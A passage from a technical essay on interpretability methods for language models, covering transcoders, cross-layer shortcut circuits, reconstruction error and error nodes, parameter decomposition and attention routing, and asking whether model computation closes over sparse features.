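This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Computing the full tables for a real MLP would take an enormous amount of computation. But the average of $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$ over random vectors $v$ is the same quantity up to a constant factor, so we can estimate it by nudging the input in random directions and comparing how the two outputs change. For the nudge (1, −1, 0), the target's output changes by (1, −1, 0) and the transcoder's output doesn't change.

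It makes sense to match the Jacobian because it reflects the weights. For a layer of ReLU neurons, it is the sum of each active neuron's output weights times its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither the Jacobian nor the mechanism.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly off. The penalty has two weaknesses. First, a transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by giving a feature large weights and a very negative bias, so that the feature has a steep slope but is barely active and adds little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty from *Circuit Tracing* reduces this advantage. The second weakness, superposition, is harder to deal with. If a feature occupies ten neurons that also help to represent other things, Olah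 expects the true Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would model those side effects too. He therefore wants a closer match but not an exact one, and nobody has said how close it should be.

### Two steps that become one

A cross-layer transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong, because its features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

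$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has a direction of its own in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

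A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which together form a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the whole formula is true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel what shouldn't be there. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but their second layer read only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

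An attribution graph based on the cross-layer transcoder would show the inputs activating a lookup feature, which produces the answer. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer runs, the network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the transcoder, the answer stays at 1 because the lookup feature has already written it.

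Constrained patching wouldn't expose the mistake. Suppose we switch off the lookup feature in the original network. If the patch covers both layers, it lowers i directly. If it covers only the first, it removes the feature's contributions to e and g, and the network's own second layer then lowers i. Either result seems to confirm the graph. To expose the mistake, an experimenter would have to change e alone, but the transcoder has no feature that represents only e.

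### Why the shortcut is cheap

A shallow network can approximate a deep one if it has enough units. The sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so a very large lookup table incurs no extra penalty as long as few of its entries are used at a time.

The penalty also rises little when a feature writes to additional layers, because it depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Nine vectors of length 1 have a length of √9 = 3 when concatenated, while nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9. The tanh widens the gap because it levels off, so further length adds almost nothing to the penalty.

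The researchers suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers. They had not yet tested either change. In an online discussion of the work, a reader who tried the first change on Qwen-3 reported little difference in how the active features were distributed over the layers. That may be because the tanh still levels off.

Another reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, such as numbers other than +1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. The reader's standard is reasonable for anyone who mainly wants to predict a model's behavior, but it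 is too weak for deciding what the model's rules run over. Adding machines A and B agreed on every sum and could be distinguished only by intervening on them.

### Shortcuts in language models

The true mechanism of a language model isn't known, so the evidence from language models is indirect. The same researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, they measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose roughly in line with depth, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

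Both results fit the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also produce part of the same pattern. If a model computes something early and then only keeps it available, the transcoder should represent it once, at the early layer, and attribute its later effects to that layer. The two kinds of transcoder in the Gemma comparison also came from different groups.

The researchers found a more specific discrepancy in a passage of the MIT software license, where Gemma-2 predicts "sell" after a list of verbs ending in "sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes "sell" in all its forms, and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The second group was also active outside the license, on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. A modest push against these features made the model predict "selling"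 instead, and the same push on a made-up license also favored "-ing" forms.

They could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph. There, the features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere. The cross-layer graph therefore suggests that the model memorized the whole passage, while the other graph suggests that it uses ordinary grammar with a small memorized correction.

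The researchers concede that the cross-layer graph may be the correct one and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the extra steps. For the verb features, the steering results are evidence against this, because steering acts on the original model and works on a text the model cannot have memorized. But the evidence comes from one passage, and a reader objected that this transcoder may have missed a feature. The researchers replied that the training penalty encourages such omissions.

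Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar loss on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the per-layer graph, some of the features in the long chain of Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Merging the Copenhagen features is harmless if later layers only preserve the same information, but a step from Copenhagen to Denmark could be one of the model's rules.

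Researchers could test whether a merged chain contains a real step by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behavior should survive if the second layer only maintains what the first wrote, and fail if the second layer turns that information into something else. Until someone runs this test on a given chain, we don't know to what extent cross-layer graphs have shorter paths because they omit steps the model really takes.

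### Pushing both models in the same way

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole, by disturbing it and the original 18-layer model in the same way and comparing the results. They altered the residual stream at one token position by adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing an earlier feature. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get one vector of change for each model.

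One layer after the disturbance, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The appendix gives a similarity of 60 to 80% for the largest transcoder. A vector that is off by 37 degrees has a normalized squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length, so most of the error at this stage probably comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

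The errors compound over further layers. The direction of the change becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can end up badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, since normalization in the original model rescales the residual stream after a disturbance.

Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well. Their error was lower after one layer, but in the largest transcoders it then grew slightly faster. So they did not show the clear advantage here that they had on the Boolean network, perhaps because each additional step through a transcoder adds its own error.

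This is a harder test than the one that produced the 0.72 correlation, because it compares the whole change in the stream, not just how strongly features affect one another. The results suggest that an edge between neighboring layers approximates the original model fairly well, but that a chain through many layers is much less reliable.

### Structure that the model ignores

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, gives a more general reason to expect unfaithful features. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. A sparse dictionary can learn one feature for each short segment of the curve, even though the network's computations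 don't use the curve.

The essay mainly criticizes methods that look at one layer's activations on their own, and it describes transcoders as a step in the right direction. But one reader pointed out, and the essay's writers agreed, that transcoders have the same problem. If an MLP rotates the plane in which the curve lies, a transcoder can learn to predict each rotated segment of the curve from the original segment. The result looks like hundreds of separate rules, but the MLP applies a single operation to the whole plane.

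In another of the essay's examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. Describing an object with separate color and shape features takes two active features, while a combined feature such as "red square" takes only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors four combined features over the separate color and shape features that the model uses.

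Some readers thought this did little harm. If the features for red squares and red circles together have the same effects as a feature for red would, the description is longer than necessary but not false. Olah similarly distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, and considers faithfulness the more serious concern. The readers' view seems fair when the aim is to learn which concepts a model represents, but less so when the aim is to learn its rules, because one rule about red things and two rules about red squares and red circles make different predictions about a red triangle.

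Other readers suggested intervening on a feature to check whether the model uses it. The reply was that this would not distinguish a true feature from one that points in nearly the same direction. The essay's title contains "may be" to acknowledge that its argument is not conclusive.

### Back to neurons

One response is to return to parts the model certainly has. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model itself computes each neuron's activation, so this approach needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error.

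They tested it on sentences where the model must choose a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the most important neurons and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, about as few units as a circuit of autoencoder features needs. Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those entries.

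Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

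This is good evidence for the two-step account of the Dallas prompt, because the analysis used no transcoder that could have introduced the steps. But the readable circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and some of the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". The edges are also approximations, because Arora and colleagues compute them while holding attention patterns, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values for the prompt, much as attribution graphs of features do.

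In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same group automated the sorting of neurons. They calculate how much each token in the prompt contributes to a neuron and how much that neuron contributes to each likely next token, then cluster neurons with similar results. A researcher's expectations influence these clusters less than they influence supernodes formed by hand, although someone still has to choose the number of clusters.

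Arora and colleagues also cite work by Gao and colleagues (2025) on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained from the start to have sparse circuits. Most of their weights are zero, so there are fewer connections to follow and no need for a replacement model. However, finding a readable mechanism in a specially trained model doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer has one.

### Taking the weights apart

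Parameter decomposition splits up a trained model's weights instead of its activations. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the reasoning, if training encodes a model's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first such method divided a network into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues made this more practical in 2025 by using rank-one matrices, the simplest kind, as the components.

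Each weight matrix then becomes a sum

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

in which piece $c$ reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops the approach further, writes the reconstructed output for an input $x$ as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is above zero only if the piece matters at that token. If a transformer has wired-in rules in its weights, a piece that reads one feature and writes another is a natural candidate for one.

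In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build a test of mechanistic faithfulness into the training. A separate network estimates which pieces are necessary for a given input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should then leave the model's output unchanged. If two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same quantity, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so the method counts both as necessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an algorithm searches for the most damaging ones.

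This should rule out both failures in the toy models. The pieces and a small remainder must add up to the original weights, so if one piece memorized a data point that the network doesn't treat specially, something else would have to cancel it, and removing only one of the two would change the output. Each piece also belongs to a single matrix, so unlike the lookup features, it cannot write past the next layer.

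Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed an average of 205 for each token. When they ran it with only the necessary pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after roughly 8 to 12% of its training.

The adversarial test gave weaker results. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the model's output and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical probability distributions. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when the predictions had nothing useful in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to searches that long.

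They also compared their pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. When each method was trained in its standard way, the pieces damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on. It is therefore hard to tell from this comparison how much of the better fit comes from finding the model's real mechanism.

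Even a fully faithful decomposition would leave part of each rule unexplained. It would show what a piece reads and writes, but not when the piece matters, which a separately trained network estimates. Inside an MLP, pieces of the first matrix also affect pieces of the second through 3,072 nonlinear neurons, so their effects aren't additive, unlike those of transcoder features.

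## What the error nodes leave unexplained

A transcoder leaves out whatever part of the MLP's output its features don't reconstruct, even if every feature matches a real mechanism. Attribution graphs represent that part with error nodes. Whether closure holds depends on how much the errors contribute and whether they carry information about the prompt that the features lack.

### An exact match from any dictionary

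The local replacement model's exact match with the original may sound like evidence for closure, but the corrections guarantee it. If $y$ is the true output of an MLP and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction, the local replacement model uses

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

and the reconstruction cancels out. Suppose the true output is (3, 1). A good transcoder might reconstruct (2.8, 1.1), which leaves a correction of (0.2, −0.1). A transcoder with random features might produce (−5, 4), which leaves a correction of (8, −3). Both pairs add up to (3, 1). A transcoder with no features at all also passes, because the correction is then the whole output. Its graph would contain only tokens, errors and outputs, and it would match the original model perfectly while explaining nothing that the MLPs do.

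The corrections still let researchers see how much of a feature's input came from errors. The size and effects of the corrections are the evidence about closure.

### The size of the gap

In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, averaged across layers. In the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7%. Such percentages usually compare squared lengths. If these do, the error vector would be roughly 34% as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and 47% as long in Haiku.

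Without the corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on about 50% of next tokens, but this figure depends on how Ameisen and colleagues selected the prompts. They sampled passages at random from an open dataset of pretraining text and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In one of these passages, a conversation ends with "Goodbye. Good" and the next word is "luck".

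The confidence limit probably lowers the agreement between the two models by removing easy tokens, while requiring the original model to be right probably raises it by removing many cases where that model was close to guessing. So the 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. It is far better than chance, since a model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the test is strict because errors build up from layer to layer. But leaving out the errors changed the answer on the other half of the prompts. Some of those changes may have happened because later features received inputs unlike any in the transcoder's training.

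### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from errors. They use two scores, both based on the scaled edges from the pruning procedure. Let $e_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and let $w_t$ be the node's influence on the output. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

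where $I_{\text{tokens}}$ and $I_{\text{errors}}$ are the total influence on the output of the prompt's tokens and of the error nodes. Completeness looks one step back from each node. The replacement score follows each path back to where it starts, which is always either a token or an error.

Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the output. At each of these four steps, the earlier node supplies 90% of the next node's input and an error node supplies the other 10%. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Small errors at each step can therefore account for about a third of what reaches the output.

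Ameisen and colleagues present one graph as representative. It shows why the 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Its completeness is 0.80 and its replacement score is 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. So even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. On average over their dataset, too, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

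The similar completeness scores suggest that the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score comes mostly from its shorter paths. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length from the Copenhagen prompt (2.3 and 3.7 steps) gives about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. If some of the short paths skip steps that the model takes, as the work on unfaithful circuits suggests, part of the improvement doesn't bring us closer to a complete account of the model.

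Pruning a graph enough for people to read it widens the gap further, because the influence of deleted nodes then counts as error. Pruning the acronym prompt's graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scores only 0.58.

### A refusal that the graph can't trace

In some cases, error nodes make up almost the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capital letters, for an office macro that would find and steal passwords. Haiku refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what activated those features.

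Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the text looks so unlike the transcoder's training data. But the model still recognized the request well enough to refuse, and most of the information behind that refusal seems to have passed through activity that no feature captured. This matters for closure, because a symbolic account of Haiku would have to include whatever the model used to process those words.

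### Newer transcoders

Later transcoders have better scores, but these don't show that the gap is closing. Draye and colleagues report that their cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. The unexplained 20 to 30% is similar to or larger than Haiku's 21.7%, yet both graph scores are well above those of the "telephone" graph. The models and prompts differ, and graphs of simple prompts may rely less on errors. One of Draye and colleagues' examples, in which GPT-2 completes 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The scores are more useful for comparing methods on the same prompts than for comparing results from different laboratories.

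Draye and colleagues tried to close the gap by training directly for a high replacement score, since reconstruction error is only a stand-in for it, but their results were unstable and noisy.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between a replacement model and the original, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. The replacement chose a different next token 13.6% of the time with an average of 0.1 active features per token in each layer, and 9.2% of the time with an average of 10. It also stayed coherent over thousands of tokens.

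These numbers are not comparable with the 50% above, because the replacement keeps the MLPs of the model as it was before fine-tuning. The transcoders only add an approximation of what fine-tuning changed:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

With the old MLPs and no transcoders, the model differed from the fine-tuned one on only 28.5% of tokens. The features therefore account for at most 19 percentage points of the agreement, and the rest comes from the old MLPs, whose computation nobody has translated into features. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they give up insight into the base model to look more closely at fine-tuning, and that the difference between the old and fine-tuned MLPs is far easier to decompose than a full MLP. For closure, the output of every old MLP counts the same as an error node, because both lie outside the vocabulary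 of features.

### Three readings of the error

What the gap means for closure depends on what is in it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a simple model of the errors that autoencoders make. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of $n$ sparse features plus something denser, and an autoencoder has learned the $m$ most common features, though imperfectly. Its error is then

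$$\mathrm{error}(x) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\, y_i \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(x) \;+\; \mathrm{Introduced}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ is its strength. Each term corresponds to a different reading of the error:

- **Unlearned features.** The model has more sparse features than the dictionary does. Larger dictionaries should pick up rarer and rarer ones, and the error should shrink toward zero.
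- **Dense structure.** Part of the vector isn't a sparse sum of directions. It could be noise, or information in some other form, and no sparse dictionary will capture it. The error should level off above zero as dictionaries grow.
- **Introduced error.** The dictionary has roughly the right features but gets their directions or strengths slightly wrong. A larger dictionary of the same kind should make much the same mistakes, so the error should again level off, but a better training method could reduce it.

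The evidence suggests that the error levels off as the dictionary grows, which would count against the first reading as a full explanation. Engels and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024), who trained autoencoders of many sizes and found that a curve with a constant term fitted the error best. On that curve, some error remains however large the dictionary becomes.

### Separating the parts

To tell the three terms apart, Engels and colleagues ask how much of the error a linear function of the original vector can predict. A feature missing from the dictionary can leave an error that is predictable in this way. Suppose the first number in a vector is the strength of "Texas" and the second is the strength of "inside parentheses". If the dictionary contains only "Texas", it rebuilds (2, 1) as (2, 0), and the error is (0, 1). For every vector (a, b), the error is (0, b), which is a linear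 function of the vector.

If the dictionary contains both features but sets any "Texas" strength below 0.5 to 0, then true strengths of 0, 0.4 and 2 give errors of 0, 0.4 and 0. No straight line passes through those three points, so a linear function can't predict the error, even though the dictionary itself introduced it.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activation vectors. The linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. This linear part was smaller for larger dictionaries, which fits the idea that it contains features missing from the smaller ones. In the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude, but in other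 layers it shrank somewhat as width increased.

A new autoencoder trained only on the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained only on the linear part. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, although the differences are small.

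Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. If the encoder were only choosing poor strengths for good directions, choosing better strengths should reduce this error. They tried an algorithm that searches for good strengths for each vector, using the same directions and number of features. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So if the dictionary causes this error, the problem is probably the directions it learned or the limit on how many features can be active.

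The method can't separate the three terms cleanly. To test it, Engels and colleagues built vectors from known features and added noise to stand in for either dense structure or introduced error. Their estimates tracked the right kind of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, but the estimate of introduced error also picked up some dense noise. The method did not work as expected when they built the vectors from random directions instead of directions an autoencoder had learned. It seems safe to conclude that larger dictionaries would remove only part of the error, but it is still unclear how much of the rest comes from the model and how much from the dictionary.

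All of this concerns autoencoders. A transcoder has to imitate a computation as well, so its share of introduced error could well be larger.

### Whether later layers respond to the errors

Dense structure would not threaten closure if it did not affect the rest of the model. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which made the model's predictions worse. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Later layers are therefore about as sensitive to the nonlinear part, which larger dictionaries fail to learn, as to the linear part.

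As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee (2024) found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised its loss more than random changes of the same size did. This difference disappeared in follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, which used more realistic random changes, in the direction from one real activation vector to another. A likely explanation is that a model's activations rarely vary along most random directions, so later layers don't respond much to changes in those directions.

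The follow-ups show that autoencoder errors aren't unusually destructive, but the errors still aren't harmless. An error affects the model about as much as an equally large step from one text's vector toward another's, and a model has to respond to such steps to treat different texts differently.

Swapping the errors between two prompts is the more telling test of closure. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for finding the network of readable features that causes a particular behavior, and these graphs can also include error nodes. Researchers later ran the swap while re-examining a circuit for verb agreement in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The model had to predict a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". When the researchers replaced errors in the residual stream with those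 from a sentence whose subject had the other number, the model's predictions shifted toward the other form of the verb, so the errors carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

The same researchers also replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node set to its average, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring a few dozen features in the 18th and 19th layers to their original values raised it to around 0.8. Errors in earlier layers therefore appear to help compute features that are readable in later ones. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they used only sentences on which the model was confident. Replacing so many errors at once may also have given later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. This is less of a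 concern for the swaps, because general disruption probably wouldn't favor the verb that fits the other sentence.

### What each reading means for closure

Closure therefore fails on at least some prompts for the dictionaries researchers have now. It might also fail for a better dictionary, depending on which of the three readings is correct.

Unlearned features would be the least serious problem. Suppose someone watching a machine do column addition records the digits but misses the carry marks. In 47 + 38 and 42 + 35, the tens column contains a 4 and a 3, but the machine writes 8 in the first case and 7 in the second. The digits in a column don't determine the answer, so closure fails for a vocabulary of digits alone. It holds once the vocabulary includes the carry. If errors consist of unlearned features, the model could still be running rules over sparse features, although the complete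 list might be far too long for anyone to compile.

If later layers use information that isn't a sparse sum of directions, then no sparse dictionary can provide a complete list of features and rules, and Smolensky was right about these networks. Adding dense variables to the vocabulary would restore closure, but only trivially.

Introduced error would mean that the measurements are wrong. Similarly, an observer who misreads a machine's faint carry marks will find identical records leading to different answers, even though the machine follows its rules perfectly. Introduced error could also explain the swapped errors in Gemma-2. If the dictionary underestimates a "plural" feature, the missing strength ends up in the error, so swapping the error moves that strength too. The model might then satisfy closure for features close to the ones in the dictionary. But nobody has found those features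 yet, and the present graphs could not count as evidence for this hypothesis.

The first reading is probably true of part of the error, since larger dictionaries reduce it, but Engels and colleagues' results make it unlikely to be true of all of it. Of the other two readings, only dense structure would rule out a symbol system, and their method can't measure how much dense structure there is.

### Faults in real computers

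A defender of the symbolic account might compare the errors to hardware faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in a computer's memory. Classicists could accept such faults as exceptions to closure.

Error nodes are not much like hardware faults. Hardware faults are rare, come from outside the program, and have nothing to do with the numbers the machine is adding. A graph has errors throughout its layers and positions on every prompt, and they depend systematically on the text. Engels and colleagues could predict between 70% and 95% of the variation in the errors' size from the activation vector, and larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Faults also tend to produce wrong answers, while the errors in Gemma-2 helped the model choose the right verb, and those on the scrambled request probably helped Haiku refuse.

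A better comparison is with the small voltage variations in every working computer. A circuit may treat anything below one volt as 0 and anything above two volts as 1. Signals of 0.1 and 0.3 volts both count as 0, and the next gate sends out a clean signal in either case. Computers satisfy closure over bits because each step discards the variation from the step before, so it never affects the answer.

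Transformers could in principle do something similar, since a threshold can absorb small disturbances, but a feature's strength usually matters as well as whether it is active. In the invented graph for the Dallas prompt, an error contributed 0.3 of the 1.8 that "say Austin" received. Without the error, the feature would still exceed its threshold of 1, but its strength would fall to 1.5, changing everything that depends on that strength. A digital gate would produce the same output in both cases. Engels and colleagues found that each part of the error affects the loss in proportion to its size, which also suggests that later layers do not remove much of it.

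The errors could still come to resemble voltage noise in a digital circuit if better dictionaries made them small and later layers ignored them. Researchers could test whether later layers ignore the errors by swapping them between prompts.

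## What passes through the residual stream and attention

An attribution graph relies on the original model's residual stream and attention heads to connect one feature to the next. In a calculator, these would correspond to the wires that carry digits between circuits and the controls that determine which digits go where. We don't count the wires among the rules of arithmetic, because they deliver each digit unchanged. The case for closure is weaker if a transformer's wiring changes what it carries, or if something other than features controls the routing.

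### Copying and looking up

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which one feature can influence a later one: through the residual stream alone, through attention heads, or through other features. A token or feature can also affect the output directly through the stream or the heads.

Apart from the rescaling by normalization, the residual stream is a wire. An attention head's matrix, $W_O W_V$, can do more than copy.

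For example, let $j$ and $t$ be the directions for "Michael Jordan" and "Tom Brady", and let $b$ and $f$ be those for "basketball" and "football". All four have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Two heads might have the matrices

$$M_{\text{copy}} = jj^{\top} + tt^{\top}, \qquad M_{\text{lookup}} = bj^{\top} + ft^{\top}$$

Given $2j$, the copying matrix returns $2j$ and the lookup matrix returns $2b$. The lookup matrix is in effect a small table of rules that map athletes to sports, but each rule can have only one premise. A linear map's output for two features together is the sum of its outputs for each, so the matrix couldn't store an entry like the one for (7, 8, 0) in column addition.

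Heads in real models seem to do both. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and it answered "grand" (large). In their graph of feature interactions, a limited group of attention heads carries the edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, so these heads deliver a different concept from the one they pick up.

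### From Michael Jordan to basketball

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. In the graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" through "say a sport" features, which promote several sports. Another runs from the Michael Jordan features through basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". An edge also runs directly from the Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" logit, and only attention heads carry that influence.

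An edge from a person's name to a sport can arise in two ways. The heads may look up the sport, as $M_{\text{lookup}}$ does, which would be work that no feature describes. Or the features' decoder vectors may already contain some of the basketball direction, so that the heads only have to copy it. Suppose the edge's fixed weight is 0.8. The head could produce this weight by turning a decoder vector of $j$ into $0.8b$, or by copying all of a decoder vector of $j + 0.8b$. One could tell the two apart by measuring how strongly the decoder vector promotes "basketball" before it goes through any head. Ameisen and colleagues note that a complex set of mechanisms seems to add information about Jordan at the position of his name, which makes copying at least plausible.

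Closure holds either way, because the logit still depends on the feature's activation, a fixed weight and the attention weight. "Michael Jordan promotes basketball" is therefore a rule over features, even if a matrix carries it out rather than another feature. But if the decoder vector already contains the sport, the feature's label is less accurate, because the feature is closer to a short record about Jordan than to a name.

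The direct routes can also combine evidence, although no single route can test for two premises. Suppose Jordan adds 2 to the logits for "basketball" and "Chicago", and "sport" adds 2 to those for "basketball", "football" and "tennis". "Basketball" then has 4 and the others have 2, which gives it a probability of 71% if these are the only options. In experiments on the real model, suppressing either the "sport" group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a comparatively small effect on the other group, which fits with the two groups contributing in parallel.

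A direct edge can also represent a chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads and a vector can also bypass them, there are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible paths through ten layers. The edge sums over all these paths, so we can't tell from it which heads were involved or whether there was one step or five.

### A dense path around the features

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added another matrix to the transcoder itself. Their skip transcoder predicts the MLP's output as

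$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

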